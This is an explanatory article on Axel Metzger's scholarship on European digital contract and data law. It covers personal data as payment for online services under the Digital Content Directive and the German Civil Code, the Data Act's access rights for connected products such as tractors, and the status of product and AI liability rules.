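# Axel Metzger on European data, digital contract and AI law

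## Metzger's work and the European laws it concerns

Axel Metzger is a German legal scholar who has held a chair in civil law and intellectual property law at Humboldt University of Berlin since 2014. He works on private law, the law between people and companies, especially as it applies to software, inventions and data. In 2016 he argued that someone who uses a "free" online service, and lets the provider use personal data in return, has made a contract with duties on both sides. Since then the European Union has passed laws on digital contracts, on the data that connected machines produce and on defective software. Metzger commented on the contract and data laws while they were still drafts. He has published almost nothing on liability for defective software, so a reader looking for his views on that subject has to start from his work on contracts.

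### Career and fields

Metzger worked on copyright before he turned to data. He studied law in Hamburg and Paris and took a doctorate in copyright law at universities in Munich and Paris, according to the faculty profile *Prof. Dr. Axel Metzger, LL.M. (Harvard)*, from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. His thesis was about contracts over moral rights in Germany and France. Moral rights are the part of copyright that protects an author's personal tie to a work, such as the right to be named as its author. Like moral rights, personal data are awkward to trade because they are tied to a person.

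From 2001 to 2007, Metzger was a research fellow at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg that studies comparative law and private international law, the rules that determine which country's courts hear a cross-border dispute and which country's law applies. He also earned a master's degree at Harvard during those years. In 2008 he completed his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors. The thesis, a 622-page work on legal method, examines the general principles of European private law that courts can fall back on when no statute settles a case. He held a chair in Hannover from 2008 to 2014, then moved to Humboldt, where he was dean of the law faculty from 2022 to 2024.

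Metzger was a founding director of the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre on the digital society, until March 2019. He has repeatedly appeared as an expert on copyright and patent reform before the Bundestag (the German parliament), ministries and EU institutions, according to the institute's profile, *Prof. Dr. Axel Metzger, LL.M. (Harvard)*. He also heads a conciliation board for disputes over IT projects. Since 2010 he has been a founding editor of JIPITEC, an open-access journal on intellectual property, information technology and e-commerce law, which has published some of his papers on data. In 2022 he and Simon Schrör published an article on how lawyers use professional journals to accompany legislation.

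Metzger's main fields are open source licences, patents and plant varieties, data markets, and digital contracts. His open source work is the oldest. He and Till Jaeger published an article on open source software and German copyright in 1999, and their textbook on the subject reached its fifth edition in 2020. His work on plants includes writing on the European Patent Office's decisions on broccoli and tomatoes, and a commentary on plant variety law that he edited with Herbert Zech.

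Metzger began writing on data and digital contracts in 2016, and the timing of his work closely follows that of EU legislation. In December 2015, the Commission proposed the Digital Content Directive, which gives consumers rights against traders who supply faulty digital content or services. Metzger's essay on data as payment came out the next year, and a joint statement on the proposal with Zohar Efroni and two other colleagues in 2018. After Germany turned the directive into national law, he wrote the commentary on the new provisions. His work on the Data Act, the EU regulation on data from connected products, was timed similarly. A study for the German economics ministry, written with Heike Schweitzer and four others, appeared in 2022. He and Schweitzer published two articles on the draft in 2023, and he alone published a chapter on contracts under the finished act in 2024. An objection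 to a draft may not apply to the law as passed, and Metzger might have put a view he set out with Schweitzer differently on his own.

*Publications by Prof. Dr. Axel Metzger, LL.M. (Harvard)*, the faculty's list at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, runs to 2024 and contains no title on artificial intelligence or product liability. Metzger discussed AI training in October 2025 at the annual meeting of GRUR, the German association for intellectual property law. His slides, *Journalismus in der Krise* (Metzger, 2025), cover what copyright can do for a struggling press and treat the training of AI models on media content as one of two problem areas. There is much less material from him on AI than on data contracts, which he has written papers about for a decade.

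### Directives and regulations

The EU makes law for private parties mainly in two forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state, with the same wording and from the same date. A directive requires each state to achieve a certain result by a deadline, but the national parliament decides how to word the rules and where to put them in national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, are both regulations.

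The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for certain damage caused by defective products. The EU adopted it on 23 October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform*. Germany has moved faster than Austria. The German government sent parliament its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), after the chamber of the federal states had decided in January 2026 to comment on it. The Austrian blogger and software maker Alex Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the Bundestag passed the act on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, he writes, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and no government bill had followed as of 4 December.

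If Austria misses the deadline, a person injured there by faulty software cannot sue the maker under the directive. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a directive creates no duties for private parties until a state has transposed it. Austrian judges would have to interpret the existing act of 1988 in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows, and the injured person might have a claim against the Austrian state for transposing the directive late.

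The Digital Content Directive leaves much to national law, even if every member state transposes it on time. On the matters it covers, member states generally may not give consumers more or less protection than the directive does. These matters include conformity, meaning that a product matches the contract and the quality a buyer may reasonably expect, including updates. But Article 3(10) leaves general contract law to the member states, including the rules on how a contract is formed, when it is void and what effects it has.

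That is a large gap, because the directive's rights apply only where there is a contract. Suppose someone installs a fitness app that costs no money and ticks a box allowing the provider to use their data for advertising. The directive does not settle whether the user has accepted an offer or neither side meant to be bound, or whether the parents have to agree if the user is fifteen. Nor does it settle whether the data are the user's side of an exchange, so that the provider may withhold the service until it receives them, or what is left of the contract if the user later withdraws consent, as the GDPR always allows. A German court has to work out the answers from the Civil Code, which dates from 1900, and it looks to scholars where the code is ambiguous or has no rule.

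German legislators also had to decide how to fit digital products into contract law, which sorts agreements into types such as sale, lease and services, each with its own rules on defects. Digital products fit none of these types neatly. In the title of a 2019 article, Metzger presented the alternatives as a new type of contract in the Civil Code or a selective reform. The Bundestag added 22 new sections, numbered 327 to 327u, to the part of the code that covers all contracts, so they apply across the existing types. Metzger's 169-page commentary on those sections appears in one of the major reference works that German judges keep at hand, and it is probably the work of his most likely to influence court judgments.

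### Contract, tort and intellectual property

Private law has several ways of deciding who holds a right and who bears a loss, and one connected product illustrates three of them. Suppose a woman buys a robot lawnmower from a garden centre. It steers by camera, maps her garden, sends data to the manufacturer's server and receives updates from it.

*Contract* law deals with what the parties promised each other. The garden centre owes the buyer a mower that conforms to the contract, and if the mower drives in circles, she can demand a repair and, failing that, some or all of her money back. Only the parties to a contract have such claims, so she can bring one against the manufacturer only if she has a contract with it too, which she may well have made when she set up the app. Under EU law, a planting-advice app that she orders separately falls under the Digital Content Directive, while the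 software built into the mower falls under its sister directive on the sale of goods.

*Tort* law deals with losses between people who may have no contract with each other. If the mower runs over the neighbour's foot, the neighbour can claim from the manufacturer without having bought or signed anything. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code the neighbour must, in principle, show fault, while under the Product Liability Act it is enough that a defect caused the injury. The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), keeps these two routes separate in its overview of AI liability. It also treats separately the liability of whoever uses or operates the system, in this case the woman with the mower. Whether software on its own was a "product" used to be disputed. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product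 Liability Regime* points out that the new directive now expressly lists software as one, including any AI.

*Intellectual property* gives its holder a right against everybody, even without a contract or an injury. Copyright in the control software lets the manufacturer forbid strangers to copy and sell the program. A patent on the navigation method would let it stop competitors from using the method, even if they had never seen the code. The buyer owns the mower but has little more than permission to run its program. Intellectual property law can also restrict the manufacturer. If it trained the mower's image recognition on photographs gathered from the internet, it copied other people's works and needs either their permission or a statutory exception.

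The map of the garden falls outside this scheme. German law recognises ownership only of physical objects, and a map on a server is not one. A machine's automatic log normally has no human author, so copyright does not cover it either. The manufacturer controls the data only because they are stored on its server. Before the Data Act, the terms the buyer clicked through largely determined who could use them. The act now gives her rights of her own to such data, and the GDPR also applies where the data reveal something about her. Since there was no property right to analyse but there were many contracts, this may be why Metzger, who trained in intellectual property, writes about data mostly as a contract lawyer.

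### The laws and their status

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove a claim based on fault, but it never became law. Meyer and Krumm (2025), in a conference talk on AI liability, date its withdrawal to February 2025. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* treats the withdrawal as part of a broader shift from compensation after damage to duties that companies must meet beforehand.

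The text and data mining exception, which is in force, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, but the rightholder can opt out where the purpose is commercial. Lawyers disagree about whether training AI models counts as such analysis, as the managing director of VG WORT, the German collecting society for writers, notes in a paper on licensing. In its *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025*, the Munich court LG München I applied the exception to copying works to assemble training data, but not to training the model itself. The case then went to appeal.

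This section describes the position as of 5 December 2026. Germany's new product liability rules take effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

| Law | Year | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679 | 2016 | Sets the conditions for using personal data; consent must be free, and people can withdraw it | Applies since 25 May 2018; the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 |
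| Digital Content Directive, (EU) 2019/770 | 2019 | Gives consumers rights over faulty digital products, whether they pay with money or with personal data | In force; member states have had to apply it since 1 January 2022 |
| Sections 327–327u of the German Civil Code | 2021 | Turn the Digital Content Directive into German law | Apply since 1 January 2022 |
| Text and data mining exception, Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 and section 44b of the German Copyright Act | 2019 (EU), 2021 (Germany) | Allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder opts out | In force; lawyers dispute whether it covers AI training |
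| AI Liability Directive | 2022 (proposal) | Would have eased proof in fault-based claims over damage caused by AI | Never adopted; the Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 | 2023 | Gives users of connected products rights to the data these products generate | Applies since 12 September 2025; the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853 | 2024 | Makes manufacturers liable without fault for certain damage from defective products, software and AI included | In force; the German act applies from 9 December 2026, while Austria has only a draft |

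## Personal data as payment for digital services

Meta charges most Facebook users nothing and earns nearly all its money from advertising, which it targets using those users' data. In the 2016 article *Dienst gegen Daten: Ein synallagmatischer Vertrag* ("Service for data: a synallagmatic contract"), Metzger argued that such an arrangement is an exchange in the legal sense. In a synallagmatic contract, each side owes its duty in exchange for the other's, so one side may withhold performance until the other performs. In 2017 Metzger published a shorter English paper on the parties' rights and duties, followed in 2020 by *A Market Model for Personal Data*, which took account of the finished Digital Content Directive.

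Whether personal data count as payment matters because, under German law, someone who gives a thing away or lends it for free is liable only for intent or gross negligence. If they do, the user can expect the service to work, and the provider can stop the service if the user doesn't supply the data.

### From the click to the contract

The provider's terms of use are the offer. They describe the service, the data the provider wants, and how it will use that data. The user accepts by registering or by using the service, because German law lets people accept an offer through conduct.

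A contract is easy to see when somebody fills in a form and ticks a box. It is much harder to see when a visitor opens a news page that sets a cookie and doesn't know that anyone has offered anything. In *Data-Related Aspects of the Digital Content Directive*, Metzger, Efroni and colleagues (2018) wanted the directive to protect both kinds of user. Like the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, they feared that a rule covering only data that consumers actively hand over would reward traders for collecting data without asking. National law still determines whether the cookie visitor has made a contract at all.

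On Metzger's reading, the contract is synallagmatic, and the user has a duty to supply the agreed data and to allow the agreed use. Supplying data could instead be seen as only a condition of getting the service, since a social network has little reason to sue a member who withholds a date of birth. On that view, a user who withholds data breaks no promise. The difference matters when something goes wrong after sign-up, because the Civil Code's rules on withholding performance and ending an exchange presuppose that both sides owe something.

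Only some of the data a user enters are counter-performance, meaning what one party gives in return for what the other supplies. Data count as payment if the provider wants them for more than running the service and supplies the service in return for them. A weather app needs its user's location to work, but the location becomes payment once the app also passes it to an advertising network as part of the deal. *Gaps and Opportunities* (Efroni, 2020) explains that the final directive makes a similar distinction by excluding data that the trader processes only to supply the service or to comply with the law.

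A promise to hand over data does not by itself make it lawful under the GDPR to use the data for advertising. The provider will normally also need the user's consent. Metzger separates the contract from the consent by analogy with the abstraction principle, under which German courts judge a promise separately from the act that carries it out. Someone who sells a bicycle promises to transfer ownership, then does so by handing it over. If the sale contract turns out to be void, the buyer still owns the bicycle, though the seller can demand it back. Similarly, a user's consent can be invalid, perhaps because the privacy notice was unclear, while the contract remains valid.

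Keeping the contract's validity separate from the validity of consent helps consumers. If invalid consent made the contract void, a provider that broke data protection law would also escape its duties over a faulty service. In *Stellungnahme zur deutschen und europäischen Datenstrategie und den erforderlichen gesetzlichen Maßnahmen*, a written statement for a Bundestag committee, Metzger (2020) asked the legislature to rule this out, since the provider would otherwise benefit under consumer law from its own breach.

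Article 7(4) of the GDPR is the most awkward provision for the thesis. In judging whether consent is free, courts must take "utmost account" of whether the provider makes a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need. Exchanging a service for data imposes such a condition. If the article were a ban, there would be no lawful way to perform the contract. Metzger reads it as much weaker, and in the 2020 statement called its final wording very soft. The text supports this up to a point, because courts must give the condition great weight but need not treat it as prohibited. Under the GDPR's preamble, however, tied consent is presumed not to be free. Providers also cannot avoid the problem by calling the advertising use "necessary" for the contract merely because it funds the service, an argument the Court of Justice largely ruled out in 2023.

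Even valid consent lasts only as long as the user wants, although under Article 7(3) processing that took place before a withdrawal stays lawful.

### A false birthday and a change of mind

Suppose Jonas, who is thirty, joins a free social network. In its terms, the network asks for his true age and occupation and for permission to use his profile in advertising. He consents, but falsely says that he is seventy-one and a retired admiral. Six months later he withdraws his consent and keeps posting.

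On Metzger's reading, Jonas's false details count as defective performance. Under section 320 of the Civil Code, the network may withhold its own performance, for instance by locking the account until he corrects the entries, unless that would be out of proportion to the fault. Under section 323, it may set him a reasonable deadline and then withdraw from the contract, provided the breach is more than trivial. Because the service has already run for months, a court would probably let the network end the contract only for the future, under the separate rule on long-running contracts. Not every false detail is a breach, however. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that two people who had joined Facebook before the GDPR applied could appear there under pseudonyms.

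The withdrawal of consent is a harder case, because Jonas is exercising a right. On the exchange analysis, the network may stop supplying the service because it no longer receives anything in return. It cannot claim damages, since Jonas would hardly be free to withdraw if he had to pay for doing so. In the 2020 statement, Metzger proposed that withdrawal should stay unrestricted, that the trader should then get a right to terminate, and that both sides should be bound until the trader terminates.

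In Germany, the first paragraph of section 327q keeps the contract valid when a consumer withdraws consent or uses other data protection rights. The second paragraph lets the trader terminate a continuing contract without notice, but only if it would be unreasonable to hold the trader to it until it could ordinarily end. The court must weigh both sides' interests and consider what data use is still lawful. The third paragraph bars any claim for compensation against the consumer.

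The Bundestag adopted the structure Metzger had recommended but added a hurdle. Immediate termination may well fail, because the network can still show Jonas advertisements that don't depend on his profile, and it loses little when it loses one profile among millions. But if the terms allow the network to end any account on a month's notice, the hurdle only delays termination by a month. If section 320 let the network lock the account the moment Jonas withdrew consent, the weighing exercise in the newer section 327q would be nearly worthless, so courts should probably treat section 327q as the only rule for this situation. The general rules still apply to the false birthday, which section 327q doesn't mention.

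A minor's consent to data processing can also be valid when her contract is not. In Germany, a sixteen-year-old can validly consent to data processing by an online service, but minors need their parents' approval for any contract that brings them a legal disadvantage, and the GDPR expressly leaves that rule unchanged. She would need no approval if the service were a pure gift. If she owes data in return, as Metzger's theory holds, the contract has no effect until her parents approve it, though her consent may already be valid. The provider could then lawfully use her data without owing her anything under a contract. A court might avoid this odd result by asking whether someone who consented in order to get a service really consented to data use without one.

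### Why let people trade data at all?

Metzger's market model adds a policy proposal to the contract theory. It treats users of digital services as market participants who can choose to exchange data for something they want, and Metzger argues that the law should make that market work. He made this case in a 2017 lecture, *Mehr Freiheit wagen auf dem Markt der Daten* ("Daring more freedom in the market for data"), whose subtitle refers to both the conditions and the limits of such a model.

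The argument rests partly on how people behave. Metzger told the Bundestag that people seldom use their GDPR rights but readily use their data like a currency. The argument also rests on fairness between consumers. Metzger and colleagues saw no reason why someone who pays with data should have weaker rights than someone who pays with money, since the trader profits either way. They thought the Commission had misplaced its emphasis by focusing on discrimination between business models. If the directive ignored these contracts, each country would also decide for itself how much to protect users who pay with data.

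As Metzger and colleagues noted, the Commission and the Parliament agreed that market participants increasingly see information about individuals as comparable in value to money. That makes it harder to say that the exchange of data for services is a lawyers' invention, but it does not show that users know which data a particular app takes, what the data are worth or who will receive them. Even users who know about the practice have not thereby agreed to it. Whether a click formed a contract depends on how a reasonable provider could understand it in context, not on what is common in the market.

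Metzger wants to rely on bargaining but acknowledges serious problems in the market. According to the 2020 statement, people nearly always click privacy notices away, and because they cannot put a value on their data, providers don't compete to offer a better "data price". Many digital markets also lack real competition. Metzger proposes simple icons that show how much data a service takes, software that manages people's privacy choices for them, and stronger competition law. Most importantly, consumers should have a real choice between paying with data and paying with money. Metzger wanted talks with industry about self-regulation first and a statutory duty if those failed.

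### Three objections

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the aim of protecting people who have to disclose data for digital goods. But in a 2017 opinion it warned against any rule suggesting that people can pay with data as they do with money. Data protection is a fundamental right, and the opinion compared the trade in personal data to the trade in live human organs, saying that such a market may exist but legislation should not give it a "blessing".

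Metzger and colleagues answered that a right can protect the person and still be traded. Authors' rights, the subject of Metzger's doctoral thesis, are an example. They added that the GDPR would take priority in any conflict, so the directive could not weaken it, and that refusing to acknowledge the exchange would leave consumers with less protection in a market that already exists. The last point is the strongest. The comparison with copyright is limited, since Jonas can withdraw his consent at any time, whereas an author can usually grant a publisher rights for decades.

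The civil lawyer Thomas Riehm doubts that this is an exchange of duties, because a debtor who may stop at any moment without penalty does not seem to owe anything. Metzger's position is that the debtor is bound until he withdraws. Tenants and employees can also give notice, yet they owe rent or work until they leave. But they normally have to observe a notice period, and Jonas doesn't. His "duty" to keep his consent in place therefore has almost no force for the future, and Riehm's doubt seems justified on that point. The idea of a duty still has some use for data that Jonas has already promised and falsified.

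Heike Schweitzer, a competition lawyer, accepted more of the economics and drew a different conclusion. In 2017 she argued for legislated limits on what providers may take in return for services that cost no money. Her argument rests on market failure, where free bargaining predictably gives a poor result. If users neither read nor compare data terms, a provider gains nothing by offering better ones. Metzger shares much of that diagnosis but would repair the market before restricting what people may agree to. In the 2020 statement, he also warned that very strict standards can favour large companies, which find it easier to comply than small rivals do. He was discussing quality and security requirements, but the point applies equally to limits on data use. Still, a duty to offer a paid version would itself be a legislated limit, so his position was close to Schweitzer's.

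In 2023 they published a 40-page article with Gerhard Wagner, *Datenschutz und Datenmarkt* ("Data protection and the data market"), listed among the publications of Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. According to its subtitle, the article outlines a *Marktordnung*, or market order, for the European data economy. In German economic thought, the term means a framework of rules within which competition can function. Such a framework is compatible with both the freedom Metzger had called for in 2017 and the limits Schweitzer had wanted.

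### How the directive lost a word

The idea of protecting consumers who pay no money is older than the dispute over the term "counter-performance". In *Dienst gegen Daten*, a talk that shares its title with Metzger's article, Wendehorst (2022) points to the Commission's failed 2011 draft for a common European sales law, which covered digital content whether or not the consumer paid a price. The 2015 proposal for the Digital Content Directive went further and referred to "counter-performance other than money" in the form of personal or other data. After the criticism from the EDPS, the Council and the Parliament both removed the term from the article on scope. The Parliament stressed in one of its amendments that personal data are not a commodity.

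Metzger and colleagues wanted to keep the term "counter-performance" and argued that avoiding it achieved nothing, but the legislators dropped it. The final Article 3 instead extends the directive to cases where the consumer "provides or undertakes to provide personal data", and the preamble repeats that such data are not a commodity. According to Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2020), in *Data as Counter-Performance*, the directive nevertheless makes essentially the same assessment as the proposal. Efroni likewise reads the final text as covering a bargain. The change let legislators give consumers contractual rights without approving the exchange of personal data for services.

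If the directive had called data counter-performance, a German court would have had a strong reason to apply the rules on reciprocal contracts, as Metzger's thesis holds. The directive is compatible with that reading but does not require it. The 2018 paper also proposed covering non-personal data, but the directive mentions only personal data. The paper's proposal to delete the word "actively" was adopted, but the preamble still excludes traders who only collect technical details or browsing history, unless national law treats this as a contract.

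### Pay or consent

In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that personalised advertising does not become necessary for a contract just because it finances the service. Users must be free to refuse data uses that aren't necessary for the contract and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". This paid alternative comes close to what Metzger had asked of the Bundestag three years earlier.

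That November Meta began to offer Europeans a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying about €10 a month on the web. The offer resembled the market model but differed from it in two ways. Metzger had called for alternatives free of data collection, whereas Meta still collected subscribers' data and only stopped using it for advertising. Meta also had few real rivals, so no competitor's offer kept the fee down.

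In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if the only alternative is to pay. It urged them to consider a third option, free of charge and with less intrusive advertising. A year later the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest platforms, because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026. In a paper on online tracking, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) mentions that change and makes the economic counter-argument that if regulation restricts automatic tracking, some services will become less profitable and businesses may offer less content.

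Courts have ruled both for and against smaller companies. In August 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the newspaper *Der Standard*, which required readers to either accept all data uses together or subscribe. The following month the higher regional court in Stuttgart dismissed a consumer federation's suit to make the supermarket chain Lidl tell customers that they pay for its loyalty app with data. The court held that a "price" means money, so Lidl could call the app free, but it allowed an appeal.

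None of this refutes the contract theory, because the cases concerned valid consent, platform regulation and price information, and something given in return need not be a price. Someone who swaps a bicycle for a guitar, for example, has not paid a price. The cases are a bigger problem for the market model. A large platform that has to offer a free version with less tracking can no longer insist on full data or money, so users may decline the "payment" and keep most of the service. The market Metzger wants also depends on informed customers, and the Stuttgart judgment removes a reason for companies to tell people what they are giving. The model fits Meta, the company that made the question urgent, rather badly. It fits best where a reader can choose among several publishers and refuse individual data uses.

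## Who may use the data from connected products

A modern tractor records its position, fuel use, engine temperature and gearbox faults, and sends much of this data to the manufacturer's servers. As with the robot lawnmower, the manufacturer controls the data because it runs the servers, although the farmer generates the data by driving. The Data Act calls the party with this control the data holder. If the gearbox fails during harvest, an independent repairer with the skill to fix it may be unable to read the fault history. Much of what a tractor records is not personal data, so the GDPR's consent rules don't determine who may use it.

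### Ownership or access

One solution would be to give someone ownership of the data. In January 2017 the Commission floated a "data producer's right", under which the owner or long-term user of a machine could have licensed its non-personal data and stopped others from using them. The market Metzger described in his 2017 lecture runs instead on contracts and consent, and needs no new property right. The 2022 study for the economics ministry, which he wrote with Heike Schweitzer, Knut Blind, Heiko Richter, Crispin Niebel and Frederik Gutmann, is about when the law should make a company share data it controls. They tie the answer to market failure, so a legislator would first have to show what goes wrong when it leaves the parties to bargain.

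There are good reasons to prefer a right of access over ownership of the data. A repairer can read a fault log without taking anything away from the manufacturer, but an owner could forbid this even though it costs almost nothing. Ownership would also be hard to assign when the farmer, a leasing company and the maker of the sensors have all contributed. And manufacturers already record the data without a property right to encourage them. But a right of access still leaves a lot to settle, including who can claim it, at what price and on what terms.

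### One tractor under the Data Act

Suppose a farmer buys a tractor from a dealer and later wants an independent repairer to service it. Before the sale, Article 3 obliges the dealer to explain what types of data the tractor generates and roughly how much, where the data are stored and for how long, and how the farmer can retrieve them. A dealer who didn't build the tractor has to get this information from the manufacturer. Metzger thinks the duty is very important because buyers typically don't know what a machine records. He suspects this is one reason requests for data had been rare. Moritz Hennemann and Björn Steinrötter, two other commentators on the draft, feared that buyers would get more information than they could absorb. Tractors that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also give the farmer direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible.

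If the farmer can't read the data directly, Article 4 requires the manufacturer to supply whatever data it can readily obtain, free of charge and in the same quality as it has itself. The right covers raw and lightly processed readings, but not a forecast of gearbox failure that the manufacturer's own software has calculated from them at considerable expense.

Under Article 5, the farmer can have the data sent to the repairer. The repairer may use the data only for the purposes agreed with the farmer. It may compete with the manufacturer's workshops but may not use the data to build a competing tractor. The farmer pays nothing for the transfer, though the manufacturer can charge the repairer.

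Article 8 requires the manufacturer to deal with the repairer on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. For instance, the manufacturer can't give its own workshops better terms than comparable outside workshops. Article 9 limits the price. If formatting and sending a fault history costs €30, a three-person workshop pays at most €30, because small and medium-sized businesses need only cover the cost of making the data available. A large repair chain may also have to contribute to the investment in collecting the data and pay a margin.

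Article 13 covers terms that one business imposes on another. Some are always unfair, such as a clause that excludes liability for gross negligence. Others are presumed unfair, such as one that lets the manufacturer use the farmer's data in ways that significantly harm the farmer's legitimate interests. An unfair term does not bind the business that had to accept it.

### What Metzger and Schweitzer disliked about the draft

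In their article *Shaping Markets* (2023), Metzger and Schweitzer questioned the Commission's justifications for the 2022 draft. The Commission had argued that the draft would increase competition in aftermarkets such as repair, be fairer to people who help to generate data, and protect consumers. In Metzger's view, it did not support any of these justifications with sufficient economic analysis.

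This criticism matters because each aim would lead to a different law. If the aim is to stop manufacturers from monopolising repairs, repairers need data where customers are locked in. If the aim is fairness, the farmer deserves a share even where repair is perfectly competitive. If the aim is consumer protection, an airline that leases jet engines hardly needs it. Yet the draft gave nearly every user of nearly every connected product the same right.

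Metzger calls this approach market design rather than the correction of a market failure, because the legislature decides what the market for machine data should look like without first showing where bargaining fails. He is willing to accept that too little use of jointly generated data might justify the basic right of access, but not that it justifies letting courts rewrite the contracts as well. That would require a failure in the particular kind of contract concerned. The Commission could reply that nobody can measure a market for tractor data while only tractor makers have any. That's a fair point, but it is a better argument for starting with a few products and observing the results than for one rule covering all connected products.

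Metzger and Schweitzer's most concrete objection concerned the manufacturer's own use of the data. Under what is now Article 4(13), a data holder may use readily available non-personal data only under a contract with the user. A tractor manufacturer therefore needs the farmer's agreement even to study engine temperatures and find out why a series of gearboxes keeps failing. Metzger and Schweitzer saw a hold-up problem, in which someone whose consent is required can demand a price far out of proportion to any harm the use would cause. They also noted that bargaining can involve several parties when the owner and the user are different people, as with a leased tractor.

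For most products, the cost of collecting agreements is probably a bigger worry than users withholding permission to extract better terms. A single farmer has little leverage, because the manufacturer can put the permission into the purchase documents and the farmer will sign it along with everything else. A contractor with two hundred tractors could ask for a discount in return. Second-hand machines are also a problem, because the new user may never have signed anything with the manufacturer.

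### Other ways to get the data

*Data Access under the Draft Data Act, Competition Law and the DMA* (Schweitzer and Metzger, 2023) covers data from online services as well as from products. Its comparison of the Data Act with other laws shows how unusual the Act is.

Under EU competition law, the repairer would first have to show that the tractor maker is dominant in some market. In the classic cases on refusal to supply, the courts also asked whether access was indispensable and whether the refusal would eliminate competition. Such disputes can take years. Microsoft fought the Commission's 2004 order to disclose technical information to rivals until 2007, when the EU's General Court upheld its main parts. German law requires less. Since 2021, section 20(1a) of the German Competition Act has covered businesses that depend on data another company controls, even if that company is not dominant.

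The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only designated companies, known as gatekeepers, and no tractor maker is among them. It helps shopkeepers who sell through Amazon get the data from those sales.

The Data Act applies regardless of a manufacturer's market power, although it exempts most small manufacturers. A repairer therefore doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer is dominant, which is a great advantage when a tractor has broken down. But a manufacturer with ten strong rivals has the same duties as a monopolist. The Act does treat gatekeepers differently in one respect, since they cannot receive data under Article 5. A farmer who wants Google to analyse the tractor's data has to download the data and hand them over personally, and Google may not solicit this.

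### Contracts under the finished act

Article 4(13) was law by 2024, when Metzger's chapter on the finished act appeared. In it, he repeated that the provision gives users a hold-up position well beyond what their legitimate interests require. He then worked out what sort of contracts the new rights would lead to.

The farmer can claim access without a contract. If the manufacturer refuses, the farmer can complain to the authority or go to court, which would then have to settle the details. The manufacturer, however, needs a contract to use the data. Metzger concludes that the farmer is in a strong bargaining position and that the law should generally respect what the two agree.

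Metzger makes an exception for standard terms. Farmers compare tractors by price and horsepower, and seldom by the format in which they can export engine data. Better data terms therefore win no customers, and the terms get worse, as they do in online services. Economists call this a lemon market, and Metzger accepts that it can justify court review. An airline's engine data are valuable enough for it to read the clauses, and it bears the risk if it doesn't. He also doubts whether a law on data should introduce general control of liability clauses between businesses.

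The repairer, by contrast, will read the terms carefully because the deal is entirely about data, but may still have to accept bad terms because nobody else can supply this tractor's data. Metzger therefore thinks FRAND terms suit the repairer better than a review of standard clauses.

FRAND terms are familiar from patents that everyone must use to comply with a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones. Metzger advises caution in borrowing from those cases. A phone maker can usually use the technology without the patent owner's help, so the patent owner sues, but the repairer can't get the data until the tractor maker opens its server, so the repairer will normally have to sue. Metzger expects both sides to propose terms and the court or authority to decide which proposal meets the FRAND test. Certified dispute settlement bodies under Article 10 may be better at getting the parties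 to negotiate, and parties that use them can still go to court.

Metzger would also let the farmer rely on FRAND terms, even though Article 8 is written for third parties. Free access can still be unreasonable, for example if the manufacturer releases the data only through a portal that nobody can operate. He admits that this would go beyond the article's wording.

Metzger's most debatable claim is that a repairer who has signed a contract and obtained the data should not then be able to use the FRAND rule to have a court cut the price. He sees the rule as a standard for deciding claims to access and as leverage in negotiations. A repairer who needs the data quickly could ask for an interim order instead, and competition law would still apply to abuses.

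The text of the act makes this hard to maintain. Article 9(4) limits "any compensation agreed" with a small business, so it plainly covers contract prices. Article 12(2) adds that a term is not binding if it departs, to one party's detriment, from the chapter containing the FRAND rules. A small workshop that agreed to pay €300 for data costing €30 to supply should therefore be able to refuse to pay the other €270. Metzger's argument is stronger for large repairers, because no fixed cap applies to them and "fair" leaves room for negotiation. Even for them, an interim order is of limited use when a customer needs a tractor within the week.

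The legislators met some of Metzger's concerns. He had found no guidance in the draft on how to calculate the price, and Article 9 now provides it. They made no concessions on the justification for the act or the manufacturer's own use of data, and they moved away from his position on unfair terms. The draft had protected only small and medium-sized businesses from such terms, but the final Article 13 protects every business, including the airline. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition had argued for wider protection of this kind.

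### Property after all?

Herbert Zech, Metzger's co-editor on the plant variety commentary, argued for a data producer's right some years before the Data Act. He thinks the finished act comes close to creating one. The farmer can use the data, can stop the manufacturer from using them without a contract, benefits from trade secret protection against outsiders and can pass the right of access on to others. Zech argues that these powers meet all the core criteria of property. He also finds elements of co-ownership, as when two people own a house and both may live in it, and thinks the manufacturer should have a share of the gains that reflects its part in producing the data.

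Zech and Metzger disagree about the farmer's power to refuse use of the data and name a price. Zech sees it as part of what makes the farmer's position tradable, while Metzger sees it as a hold-up problem. Metzger has the better argument. Any landowner can hold up a buyer, and most people don't regard that as an argument against owning land, but a buyer's use of land displaces the owner's. The farmer loses nothing when the manufacturer studies gearbox data, unless the manufacturer uses the data against the farmer in business, which the second sentence of Article 4(13) prohibits anyway.

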